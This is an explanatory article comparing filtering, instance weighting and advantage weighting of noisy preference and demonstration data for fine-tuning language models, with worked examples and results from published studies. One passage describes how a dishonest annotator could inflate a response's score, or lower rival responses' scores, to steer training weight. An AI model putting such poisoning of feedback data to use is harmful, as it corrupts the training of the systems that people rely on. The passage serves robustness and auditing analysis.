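# Weighting or Filtering Noisy Data When Fine-Tuning a Language Model for Alignment

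## How filtering, weighting and advantage weighting treat the same data

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Alignment is the part of fine-tuning that aims to make the model's behaviour match human goals and values. The fine-tuning examples come from paid annotators, users and the web, so they contain mistakes, careless answers and honest disagreement.

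Threshold filtering trains only on examples whose score is above a cut-off. Instance weighting keeps every example and multiplies its effect on training by its own non-negative number. Advantage weighting sets that number according to how much better a response is than expected for its prompt. It comes from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards attached to a fixed dataset without generating new responses during training. All three methods use the same formula with different weights, though papers often present them as separate techniques.

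### The data, and what SFT and DPO do with them

The simplest training example is a demonstration, which pairs a prompt with a response worth copying. A preference pair has two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. Public forums supply replies with votes. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) built two training sets in *Leftover Lunch*, one from 88,000 upvoted Reddit comment-and-reply pairs and another from 87,000 downvoted ones. Scraped text often has neither votes nor labels, so somebody has to judge its quality afterwards.

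Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses. For a prompt x and a response y, the loss is −log p(y | x), the negative log-likelihood, where p(y | x) is the probability the model currently gives to the response. The loss is large when this probability is low, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that pretraining uses the same loss, except that SFT leaves the words of the prompt out of it so that the model learns to answer rather than imitate users. The loss does not distinguish good examples from bad ones, so SFT trains the model to reproduce wrong answers as readily as right ones.

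Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and measures, for each response, how far training has shifted the log-probability away from that reference. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( c × [shift for the preferred response − shift for the rejected response] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is a constant that limits how far the model drifts. (Most papers write β for this constant, though it has a different job from the temperature β discussed below.) Standard DPO, as Lambert points out, gives every pair equal weight, whether the annotator felt strongly or could barely choose.

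The DPO gradient does have its own weighting factor, which grows when the model's ranking of the two responses disagrees with the label. This helps when the label is right, but when an annotator has mislabeled the pair, a model that ranks the responses correctly gets a larger update towards the incorrect ranking.

### Where scores come from

Any rule that treats examples unequally needs a numerical score for how good or reliable each example is. The usual scorer is a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number, the reward, instead of the next word. Developers train it on preference pairs using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Scores can also come from a second language model acting as judge, human ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, vote totals,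 or automatic checks such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the rewards it gives two responses to the same prompt. Adding two points to every answer to one question would leave the loss unchanged, so a reward of 1.5 on a cookery question and a reward of 1.5 on a legal one need not mean the same thing. A single cut-off for the whole dataset treats them as equivalent, as does a weight that depends only on the score. Subtracting the expected reward for the prompt cancels the offset, provided that the expectation is computed with the same reward model.

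### Three things that look like noise

Suppose four annotators compare two answers and one disagrees with the other three. She may have misread the instructions, be clicking at random to finish sooner, be trying to sabotage the model, or have a different view of what a good answer is. Each of these cases appears in the dataset as the same single dissenting label.

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) distinguish annotation errors from "human label variation". Errors have invalid causes, such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, and clearer guidelines reduce them. Human label variation reflects ambiguous tasks and differing perspectives, and they argue that developers should preserve it.

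*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two preference datasets and found that annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. After reading samples by hand, the researchers attributed more than 75% of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. Another asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response rejects the idea while the other lists some. It would be odd to call either choice a mistake. The researchers relied on their own reading to sort the disagreements, and they agreed with one another only moderately (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was just under 0.6 on both datasets).

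Careless annotators are hard to spot because their labels don't always look random. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that on subjective tasks, spam annotators were often less random than honest ones, since some of them give the same answer every time. Some common spam filters were also much more likely than others to remove honest people who disagreed. But a dissenting label may not reflect any view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotation responses often represent no real preference, and removing those would not suppress a minority opinion.

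Whether real disagreement counts as noise depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. If annotators extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, the designers can treat disagreement as statistical noise. If annotators supply evidence, the right treatment depends on what the evidence is about. A majority vote may be enough for a question of fact, but for community standards the spread of opinion is what needs to be measured. If annotators have the authority, as representatives of the public, to settle how the system behaves, discarding their votes needs a moral justification as well as a statistical one.

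An average score does not show how much raters disagree. A response that every rater finds mediocre and one that half of them love and half reject can both average 0.5.

### One loss, three sets of weights

Number the examples i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each a weight wᵢ of zero or more. The training loss is then

L = Σ wᵢ × [−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

that is, the ordinary SFT loss of each example multiplied by its weight, and the results added up. For preference pairs, the DPO loss takes the place of the expression in brackets. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every example the same weight. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, a software framework for training of this kind, use the same weighted sum and observe that selecting data is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) likewise describes selection as a hard version of reweighting, and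 warns that poorly calibrated weights may destabilize training.

Threshold filtering sets wᵢ to 1 if the score exceeds the cut-off and to 0 if it doesn't. Instance weighting makes wᵢ a smooth function of the score, often exp(score/β), where β is the temperature and a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) applied both rules to the same reward-labelled data. It rescaled the rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then either dropped every example with a reward at or below 0 or weighted every example by exp(reward/5). With β = 5, an example two standard deviations above the mean gets only about 2.2 times the weight of one two standard deviations below it, whereas the filter keeps the first and drops the second.

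Advantage weighting replaces the score with the advantage, which is the reward minus the reward expected for that prompt. Baheti and colleagues train a small extra network to predict the expected reward from the prompt. For each response, *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt, which takes less compute.

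Developers also differ in how they use the advantage. Baheti and colleagues discard examples with a negative advantage and weight the rest in proportion to their advantage (most of their variants also correct for how far the model has moved from its starting point). *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025), which concerns small language models, weights each response by an exponential of its advantage, scaled by a temperature, so that every response keeps some positive weight. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) links weighting to reinforcement learning mathematically by showing that, for non-negative rewards, fine-tuning with each example weighted by its reward maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward.

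Filtering and weighting share a formula but require different amounts of computation. A developer can filter the data before training starts, so the model never processes the rejected examples. Weights apply when the program updates the model, so, as Liang and colleagues note, every example must go through the model at least far enough to compute its loss.

### Five responses under each rule

In this example, five responses, A to E, each answer a different prompt. Their scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the expected rewards for their prompts are 0.95, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The cut-off is 0.55 and the temperature is 0.25. The table gives each response's share of the total weight.

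| Response | Score | Share with cut-off 0.55 | Share with exp(score/0.25) | Expected reward | Advantage | Share with positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 33% | 45% | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0% |
| B | 0.8 | 33% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 33% |
| C | 0.6 | 33% | 13% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 17% |
| D | 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 50% |
| E | 0.2 | 0% | 3% | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0% |
| Effective sample size | | 3 | 3.15 | | | 2.57 |

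The last row needs explaining. Unequal weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one, because a few examples do most of the work. The effective sample size measures by how much:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative. The exponential weights keep all five responses, but their effective sample size is 3.15, barely more than the three responses the filter kept. It would be 4.7 at a temperature of 1 and 1.8 at a temperature of 0.1, where response A would take 70% of the weight. Knowing that a developer kept all the data is therefore of very little use without knowing the weights.

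The advantage column drops A, the best-scoring response in the set, and gives half the total weight to D, which failed the cut-off. A might answer an easy question on which a typical response earns 0.95, so copying it would make the model slightly worse. D answers a prompt on which a typical response earns only 0.2, so the model can learn from it. Baheti and colleagues found negative advantages in real data too. They scored their upvoted Reddit replies with a sum of five automatic measures, including fluency and safety, and never trained on the roughly 36% whose advantage was negative. This method depends on accurate estimates of the expected rewards. If the estimate of 0.2 for D's prompt is too low, half of the training signal is based on an error.

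### What a user has to decide

The three rules treat disagreement over values differently. Suppose D's score of 0.5 comes from raters who split evenly over a moral question. The cut-off removes their disagreement from the data, the exponential weights leave it 9% of the weight, and the advantage weights give it half. Advantage weighting protects prompts on which every answer tends to score badly, as answers to contested questions may, but it does not protect minorities. Within such a prompt it still favours the answer that scores highest, so an answer that pleases only a few raters will have a negative advantage if a rival pleases most. That may be acceptable to a developer whose annotators merely extend the company's own judgement, in Coyne's sense, but none of the three rules solves the problem for a developer who recruited annotators to represent the public.

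If a bad annotator raises E's score from 0.2 to 1.0 while the expected rewards stay the same, E's share of the weight rises from zero to 25% under the cut-off, the same share as any other response that passes. It rises from 3% to 41% under the exponential weights, and from zero to 54% under the advantage weights. The filter limits how much weight a false score can add, but a response just below the cut-off needs only a tiny increase in its score to gain the full amount. Advantage weighting also lets an annotator promote a response without changing its score. If the developer estimates the expected reward from the other responses to the same prompt, the annotator can lower the scores of those responses instead.

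An auditor can check only what the developer has kept. With a filter, the auditor can rebuild the exact training set from the scores and the cut-off, and can read the examples the developer removed. For exponential weights, the auditor also needs the temperature and any rescaling of the scores. For advantage weights, the auditor needs the expected reward for every prompt and the model or sibling responses used to calculate it. This assumes the developer fixed the weights before training. Some methods recompute them as the model changes, so an example has no single weight, and the auditor can inspect its weights only if the developer saved them during training.

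## Setting a threshold and discarding what falls below it

Threshold filtering changes the dataset and leaves the training program alone, so it is the easiest of the three rules to try. A developer works through five steps:

1. Choose a scorer and score every example.
2. Sort the examples by score and read some from either side of the likely cut-off.
3. Fix the cut-off, either as an absolute score or as a percentage of the data to remove.
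4. Delete the examples below the cut-off or, if they are preference pairs, swap the preferred and rejected responses (label flipping).
5. Train one model on the cleaned data and one on the original data with the same settings, and compare them using an evaluator that played no part in the cleaning.

### Where to put the cut-off

For preference pairs, a common score is the reward gap, which is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one. The subtraction removes the arbitrary offset in rewards between prompts. A negative gap means the reward model scored the response the annotator rejected above the one the annotator preferred.

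*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes an early use of this score. The researchers trained ten reward models on Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses, and averaged the ten gaps for each pair. About 25% of the averages were below zero. They then sorted the validation pairs by average gap, divided them into groups of 500, and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% of the pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the group with the lowest gaps.

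A cut-off at zero therefore falls where the labels carry almost no information. In one pair from that region, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses ask a question back. The average gap was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models, so a single reward model would put this pair on either side of zero almost at random. A developer can read a few dozen such pairs to check whether the cut-off separates good labels from bad ones or only divides pairs in which neither response is clearly better.

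An absolute cut-off at zero removes little from a clean dataset and a lot from a dirty one. Any other absolute cut-off depends on the reward model's scale, so the developer has to choose a new one after changing the reward model. Discarding a set percentage fixes the size of the final dataset, but removes the same share however clean the data are.

### Thirteen methods on four datasets

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets for a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They trained Llama3-8B on each version of the data, first with SFT on the preferred responses and then with DPO. The datasets were Anthropic-HH (160,800 training pairs), UltraFeedback (54,825 pairs, with labels derived from GPT-4's scores), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996 pairs built around harmful prompts) and HelpSteer2 (8,677 pairs).

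The methods use five kinds of scorer:

- **LLM judge.** GPT-4o scores both responses and disputes the label if the rejected one scores higher.
- **Reward gap.** Eight reward models, trained on the dataset under test, supply an average gap, and the method acts on the lowest 10–40%.
- **Committee.** Six public reward models each dispute a label if they give the rejected response the higher reward. The method acts when all six do, or when a majority does.
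- **Prompt tags.** A tagging model labels the topics and intentions in each prompt, and the method keeps the 6,000 most complex or most diverse prompts.
- **Instruction-following difficulty (IFD).** This is the ratio of a response's perplexity (how surprising the text is to a model) with the prompt to its perplexity without it. One method scores the preferred response, and two others use the difference between the two responses.

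The table gives the average reward that a separate reward model assigned to each trained model's answers.

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| LLM judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| LLM judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
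| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| All six dispute, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| All six dispute, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Majority disputes, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority disputes, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Diverse prompts | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| IFD, remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
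| IFD gap, remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| IFD gap, flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

Removing the pairs that a majority disputed gave the highest reward on every dataset, and it was the only method that beat the uncleaned data on all four. The gains were large on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF and small on the other two. GPT-4o also compared the models' answers on 200 test prompts, and judged the answers from this method at least as good as those from uncleaned data 65–77% of the time. (Ties count in favour of cleaning, so a model that was no better would also score above 50%.)

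Yeh and Li repeated the majority filter with seven other preference-training algorithms. Counting DPO, it raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. One of the algorithms was rDPO, a variant of DPO whose loss already allows for a given rate of wrong labels. Filtering Anthropic-HH raised its reward from 4.240 to 5.390, so a noise-corrected loss does not make cleaning redundant. (Plain DPO on the uncleaned data still did better than both, at 6.001.)

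Changing the base model mattered more. With four other models trained with DPO, the filter always helped on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but on HelpSteer2 it lowered the reward for three of the four. HelpSteer2 is by far the smallest dataset, so discarding pairs may do more harm there.

### Removing a pair or flipping its label

Five of the scoring rules come in both versions, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal had the higher average reward in 16 of them.

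Flipping a label helps only if the label is reversed. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) reports a manual review of Anthropic-HH pairs, including those on which new annotators disagreed. Mislabeling accounted for 2% of these low-agreement cases. Most of the rest came from annotators setting different thresholds (37%), using different criteria (29%) or answering subjective questions (28%). Reward models may flag different pairs, so the 2% figure does not directly apply to those pairs. But some pairs have no right label. In one, both responses help a user plan a burglary, so flipping the label would only teach the model to prefer the other harmful response.

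Yeh and Li found similar problems when they read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had disputed. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, and some of the labels were correct. Discarding such pairs removes the bad prompts, whereas flipping their labels keeps the bad prompts and makes the correct labels wrong.

Flipping the majority-disputed labels on PKU-SafeRLHF cut the reward to 3.179, the most dramatic figure in the table, but part of that fall may not be due to flipping. Removing only the pairs that all six models disputed cut the reward to 3.273, even though removing the larger set of majority-disputed pairs raised it to 8.478. Flipping can't explain the drop to 3.273, because no labels were flipped in that test, and the table doesn't show how much the results vary across repeated training runs.

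Flipping labels can work when the scorer is usually right. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest gaps improved the reward models. If GPT-4's judgments are correct, flipping corrects about five labels for each one it makes wrong in the lowest group, but only about one for each one it makes wrong when the gap is near zero.

A developer can also confirm that a label is wrong before flipping it. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, flagged about 5% of Anthropic-HH and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each flagged pair with a similar pair whose label seemed to contradict it. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO for the same number of steps on four versions of the data and measured how often each model ranked held-out pairs as the human label did. Agreement was 68.45% with the uncleaned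 data, 68.76% after deleting the confirmed errors, 68.79% after deleting all flagged pairs, and 68.96% after flipping 2,890 confirmed inversions and deleting 974 pairs in which both labels or responses were faulty. The difference between flipping and deleting the confirmed errors is about 17 of 8,535 test pairs, from one full training run each, so it is too small to show that flipping is better. It does suggest that the harm in PrefCleanBench came from flipping labels without checking them.

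### Why a committee beat one judge

Suppose six judges are each right about a label 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Filtering with one judge would remove 25% of the correctly labeled pairs and 75% of the mislabeled ones. Removing a pair only when at least four of the six judges call it mislabeled would remove 4% of the correctly labeled pairs and 83% of the mislabeled ones. Requiring all six to agree would keep nearly every correctly labeled pair but remove just 18% of the mislabeled ones, which may be why the unanimous rule did so much worse than the majority rule.

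Yeh and Li give a different explanation. They read pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed, and found that the two responses were usually of similar quality, sometimes because both were harmful. They argue that GPT-4o has to favour one response and so keeps about half of these pairs, while the committee's votes are mixed, so it tends to remove them. Under their own rule, however, a 3–3 split keeps the pair. If the six models voted at random, a majority would oppose the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than GPT-4o does. The explanation therefore works only if the models tend to vote against the recorded label on such pairs.

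Real judges also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far the errors of ten language-model judges went together and found an average correlation of 0.21. The number of independent judges that would be as informative is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges were worth about 3.5. Choosing more accurate judges didn't solve the problem: three leading models from different companies were right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges were worth about two on tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. The best single judge matched or beat the whole panel.

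Those studies tested language models prompted as judges, but PrefCleanBench's reward models are not independent either. Dorka built one of the six on top of another, according to *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*. The benchmark also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of judges, because it has no run in which one committee member cleans the data alone. The reward-gap method averages eight models and still did worse than the majority rule. All eight had been trained on the labels they were checking, so the source of the judges may matter more than their number.

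A developer can check whether the committee beats its best member by comparing the two on only about 100 pairs labeled by trusted people. Hossain and colleagues used a set of that size to choose among voting rules, and their procedure picked a plain majority on all eight outside datasets.

### How much to remove

Filtering by reward gap requires choosing how much data to remove, whereas with a majority vote the votes determine the amount. Yeh and Li tested different removal rates for two methods and concluded that removing between 20% and 30% of the data works best. The table below shows the average reward at each rate, with the best result in each row in bold.

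| Dataset and method | No cleaning | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, reward gap | 6.001 | 6.143 | 5.931 | **6.333** | 6.057 |
| Anthropic-HH, IFD gap | 6.001 | **6.060** | 5.784 | 5.817 | 5.798 |
| UltraFeedback, reward gap | 4.109 | **3.992** | 3.889 | 3.842 | 3.731 |
| UltraFeedback, IFD gap | 4.109 | **4.165** | 3.719 | 3.708 | 3.992 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, reward gap | 6.318 | 5.998 | **6.482** | 5.884 | 5.870 |
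| PKU-SafeRLHF, IFD gap | 6.318 | **7.105** | 6.322 | 6.929 | 6.719 |
| HelpSteer2, reward gap | 6.509 | 5.657 | 6.534 | 6.401 | **6.544** |
| HelpSteer2, IFD gap | 6.509 | 5.814 | 6.561 | **6.750** | 6.705 |

The best level is 20% or 30%, as advised, in three of the eight rows. It is 10% in four rows and 40% in one. At 20% and 30%, cleaning beat the original data in only 7 of 16 cases. GPT-4o's comparisons support the advice better, with the best level at 20% or 30% in five of the eight rows, but the best level is the same under both measures in only three rows. In several rows, the results also rise and fall as the share of data cleaned increases. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reward-gap filtering does better than the uncleaned data at 20% but worse at 10% and 30%.

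On UltraFeedback, reward-gap filtering scored below the uncleaned data at every level, and the reward fell steadily as filtering removed more data. This may be because there were few bad pairs to remove. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspect labels, flagged 6.09% of UltraFeedback pairs, so even a 10% cut would discard many good ones. This can't fully explain the result, because Cleanlab flagged only 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, where IFD-gap filtering helped at all four levels.

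In the table of 13 methods, the reward-gap and IFD entries use the best of the four levels, usually the one with the best GPT-4o result. The majority rule had no level to tune and still came first. Someone who fixes a percentage in advance should expect worse results from the tuned methods than the table shows. It is safer to try two or three levels, including a small one, and choose between them using data separate from the final test.

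### Filters that change during training

A filter can also decide what to discard anew at every training step. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) use such a filter to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which it will learn from its own correct answers. If the model never finds a correct answer, there is nothing to reward. They therefore track pass@16, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts, as well as pass@1, its success rate on single attempts.

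Before training, TailSFT records each example's loss under the starting model. At each step it computes the current losses for a batch, drops the examples whose loss has fallen furthest from its recorded value, and updates the model on the rest. The developer sets the fraction to drop, which can stay constant or ramp, for example from zero to half the batch. An example dropped at one step can return later.

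Suppose one response's loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 and another's from 3 to 1. A fixed cut-off at 0.8 would drop the first response, which was easy from the start, whereas TailSFT would drop the second, which has improved more. In a simplified mathematical setting, Malladi and colleagues proved that a well-tuned rule based on improvement preserves the model's ability to produce correct responses at least as well as ordinary SFT or the best fixed cut-off.

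TailSFT raised the pass@16 of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, while changes in pass@1 were mixed. The largest gain was from 24% to 41%, on a test of predicting a program's output. After reinforcement learning, the TailSFT models had the higher pass@1 in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points.

Some of these comparisons also changed the learning rate (the size of each training update). On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, pass@16 after training on the BigCode dataset was 74.7% for ordinary SFT and 78.8% for TailSFT. At equal learning rates, the gain was 2.1 points instead of 4.1. Ordinary SFT at a lower learning rate reached 79.5%, though its pass@1 was about four points below TailSFT's. Three of the five comparisons after reinforcement learning started from models trained at equal learning rates, and the gains in those three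 were 1.2 to 2.6 points.

Malladi and colleagues also give a way to check whether TailSFT is worth trying. The developer takes the problems that the starting model solves some of the time and estimates how much ordinary SFT lowers pass@16 on some of them and raises it on others. The losses were larger than the gains in 11 of the 18 combinations, and TailSFT improved ten of these and left the other essentially unchanged.

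TailSFT does not remove noise. The loss stays high on a wrong answer that the model is slow to learn, so the filter would tend to keep that answer and drop correct ones that the model has learned. A developer with noisy data should remove the errors before using TailSFT.

### Failures and how to spot them

A scorer may share the bias of the data. If annotators favour long answers, a reward model trained on their choices will too, and will score a long wrong answer well above a short correct one, so the mislabeled pair passes the threshold. A sign of this problem is that the scorer agrees closely with the original labels but poorly with a small set that trusted people have relabeled.

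The evaluator can also share the bias. PrefCleanBench's main evaluator is derived from a reward model by Skywork, which trained the first versions of its Llama and Gemma reward models on the same 80,000 pairs. A later version of the Gemma model is on the committee. When Yeh and Li tried a different evaluator, it scored the model trained on uncleaned UltraFeedback above all 13 trained on cleaned versions, although the majority rule still ranked first on Anthropic-HH and HelpSteer2. Test labels can be wrong too. Song and colleagues found that three aligned models disagreed with the human label 73–83% of the time on Anthropic-HH test examples that Gemini confirmed were mislabeled, against about 37% on the whole test set.

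Filters can also delete whole topics. A scorer may rate an unusual prompt badly because few like it appeared in the scorer's training data. The developer can compare counts of topics and languages before and after filtering, which may also reveal whether the filter disfavours the writing of particular social groups. Song and colleagues exempted from deletion the 1.5% of prompts with the fewest close neighbours, and this exemption kept only 39 confirmed errors.

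The third failure is a cut-off that keeps one example and discards another that is nearly identical. To find these cases, a developer can look up the nearest neighbours of examples close to the cut-off, or score the data again with a reward model trained from a different random seed and count how many examples cross it. If many do, the developer can keep or drop each cluster of near-duplicates as a whole. Reading neighbours side by side also exposes contradictory labels. Song and colleagues found a group of pairs whose labels looked normal in isolation but contradicted those of similar prompts, and filters that score each pair on its own missed over 99% of them.

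## Giving every example its own weight

Instance weighting does not separate near-identical examples as a cut-off can, because a smooth function gives nearly equal weights to nearly equal scores. In exchange, the developer has more settings to choose and must change the training program as well as the data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a function, or weight map, that turns each score into a non-negative weight.
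2. Normalize the weights by dividing them by their mean, so that the average weight is 1.
3. Clip the largest weights to a cap and normalize again.
4. Compute the effective sample size.
5. Train one model with the weights, one without them, and one with the same weights shuffled among the examples, and compare the three.

Without step 2, weights that average 0.3 can shrink every update, much as a lower learning rate would, and the comparison in step 5 would mix the effect of weighting with the effect of smaller updates. Adam, the usual optimizer, cancels most of a constant factor, but simpler optimizers don't. Normalizing over the whole dataset is safer than normalizing within each batch, because if every batch has the same total weight, a batch of eight bad examples moves the model as much as a batch of eight good ones.

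Clipping keeps one extreme weight from undoing the benefit of a large dataset. Suppose one of 1,000 examples has a weight of 200 and the rest share the remaining 800 equally. The effective sample size is about 25. Capping the large weight at 10 raises it to 886. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes two smoother methods that make training more stable but add some bias. The first raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With exponential weights, a power of 0.5 is the same as doubling the temperature. The second replaces w with w / ((1 − λ) + λw), which never exceeds 1/λ.

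A developer who would not filter out 90% of the data should not accept an effective sample size of 10%, though no effective sample size is safe for every dataset. The weights also have to stay non-negative, because *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) found that negative weights destabilized training in its experiments.

### What the temperature does

The simplest map makes each example's weight proportional to its score. The relative weights then depend on where the scale starts. Scores of 1 and 2 give weights in the ratio 1 to 2, but adding 100 to both scores makes the weights almost equal. With the exponential map, exp(score/β), the ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the normalized weights.

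The table shows how β changes the exponential map when scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a very large dataset, the effective sample size is then exp(−1/β²) times the number of examples.

| β | Effective sample size | Weight on the top tenth | Weight on the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 14% | 42% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% | 31% |
| 1 | 37% | 39% | 16% |
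| 0.5 | 2% | 76% | 2% |

At β = 5, the value Hu and colleagues used, weighting is close to ordinary training. At β = 0.5, the bottom half of the data has almost no influence, as if a filter had removed it, but the effective sample size is 2%, compared with 50% for a filter that keeps the top half. As β falls, the exponential map concentrates weight on the few examples with the highest scores, and some of those scores will be high only because of scoring errors.

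A developer who wants a softened cut-off should weight each example by σ((score − cut-off)/β). With a cut-off of 0 and β = 0.1, a score of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.99, a score of −0.5 gets 0.01, and a borderline score of 0.05 gets 0.62. With β = 10, all three get about 0.5.

### Weighting by an annotator's confidence

For preference pairs, the weight can reflect the annotator's confidence. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) do this in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, with a method called Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization. They use human labels on 30% of the pairs to train a small language model, with 125 or 500 million parameters, to score responses. The small model then labels the other 70%, and a larger model trains on those labels. If the small model's scores for the two responses differ by m, the pair's weight is 2 × (σ(m) − 0.5), which is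 0 for a tie and approaches 1 as the gap grows.

They compared this map with three others by training Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on Anthropic-HH and on its harmlessness and helpfulness subsets. The last row of the table gives the average share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the answer from the SFT model that training started from.

| Score gap m | 2 × (σ(m) − 0.5) | σ(m) | m, up to 1 | 0.2m, up to 1 |
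|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 72.7% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 70.1% |

The first map performed best on all three datasets. The second gives even a tie half the maximum weight. The third gives full weight to a gap of 1, where the label has only a 73% chance of being right under the Bradley–Terry model.

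With human labels on 30% of the pairs, the weighted method beat DPO trained on a full set of human labels in seven of eight comparisons, by about 4 percentage points on average. Each percentage measures improvement over the model's own SFT starting point, and the starting points came from different labels, so the percentages don't compare the final models directly.

Afzali and colleagues also compared weighting with keeping only the most confident 30% or 40% of pairs. Weighting did better in all six comparisons, averaging 72.3% against 68.5% for the 30% filter. But the weighting and filtering results may come from different set-ups, because they include different scores for the same baseline. DPO with human labels on the full Anthropic-HH data scored 64.4% and 61.8% (for the two model families) in the filtering results, and 71.5% and 71.1% in the weighting results. That difference is larger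 than weighting's advantage on the same data, and every result comes from a single run.

A confident annotator can still be wrong, and the small models agreed with the human labels on only 63–69% of pairs. One of them gave a weight of 0.9999 to a pair in which a user asks how to get away with not paying taxes and both responses talk about where to download something. The weighting worked better on a pair whose responses were both "You're welcome", which got a weight of 0.03.

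### Testing whether the scores matter

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, use weights for a different purpose, which is to stop a model from losing general abilities while it learns a narrow task. An earlier method, from *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), weights each example by exp(−loss/τ), where the loss comes from the original model and τ is the temperature. Training then favours examples that the model already finds easy. DRIVE starts with a similar rule and gradually reverses it. Before normalization, the weight is

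exp( [ −λ × original loss + (1 − λ) × current loss + diversity bonus ] / τ )

where λ falls from 1 to 0 during training. The bonus is larger for examples whose internal representation in the model is unlike that of the others.

Suppose two examples have constant losses of 0.5 and 2, with τ = 0.5 and equal bonuses. The easy example starts with 20 times the weight of the hard one, and by the end the ratio is reversed.

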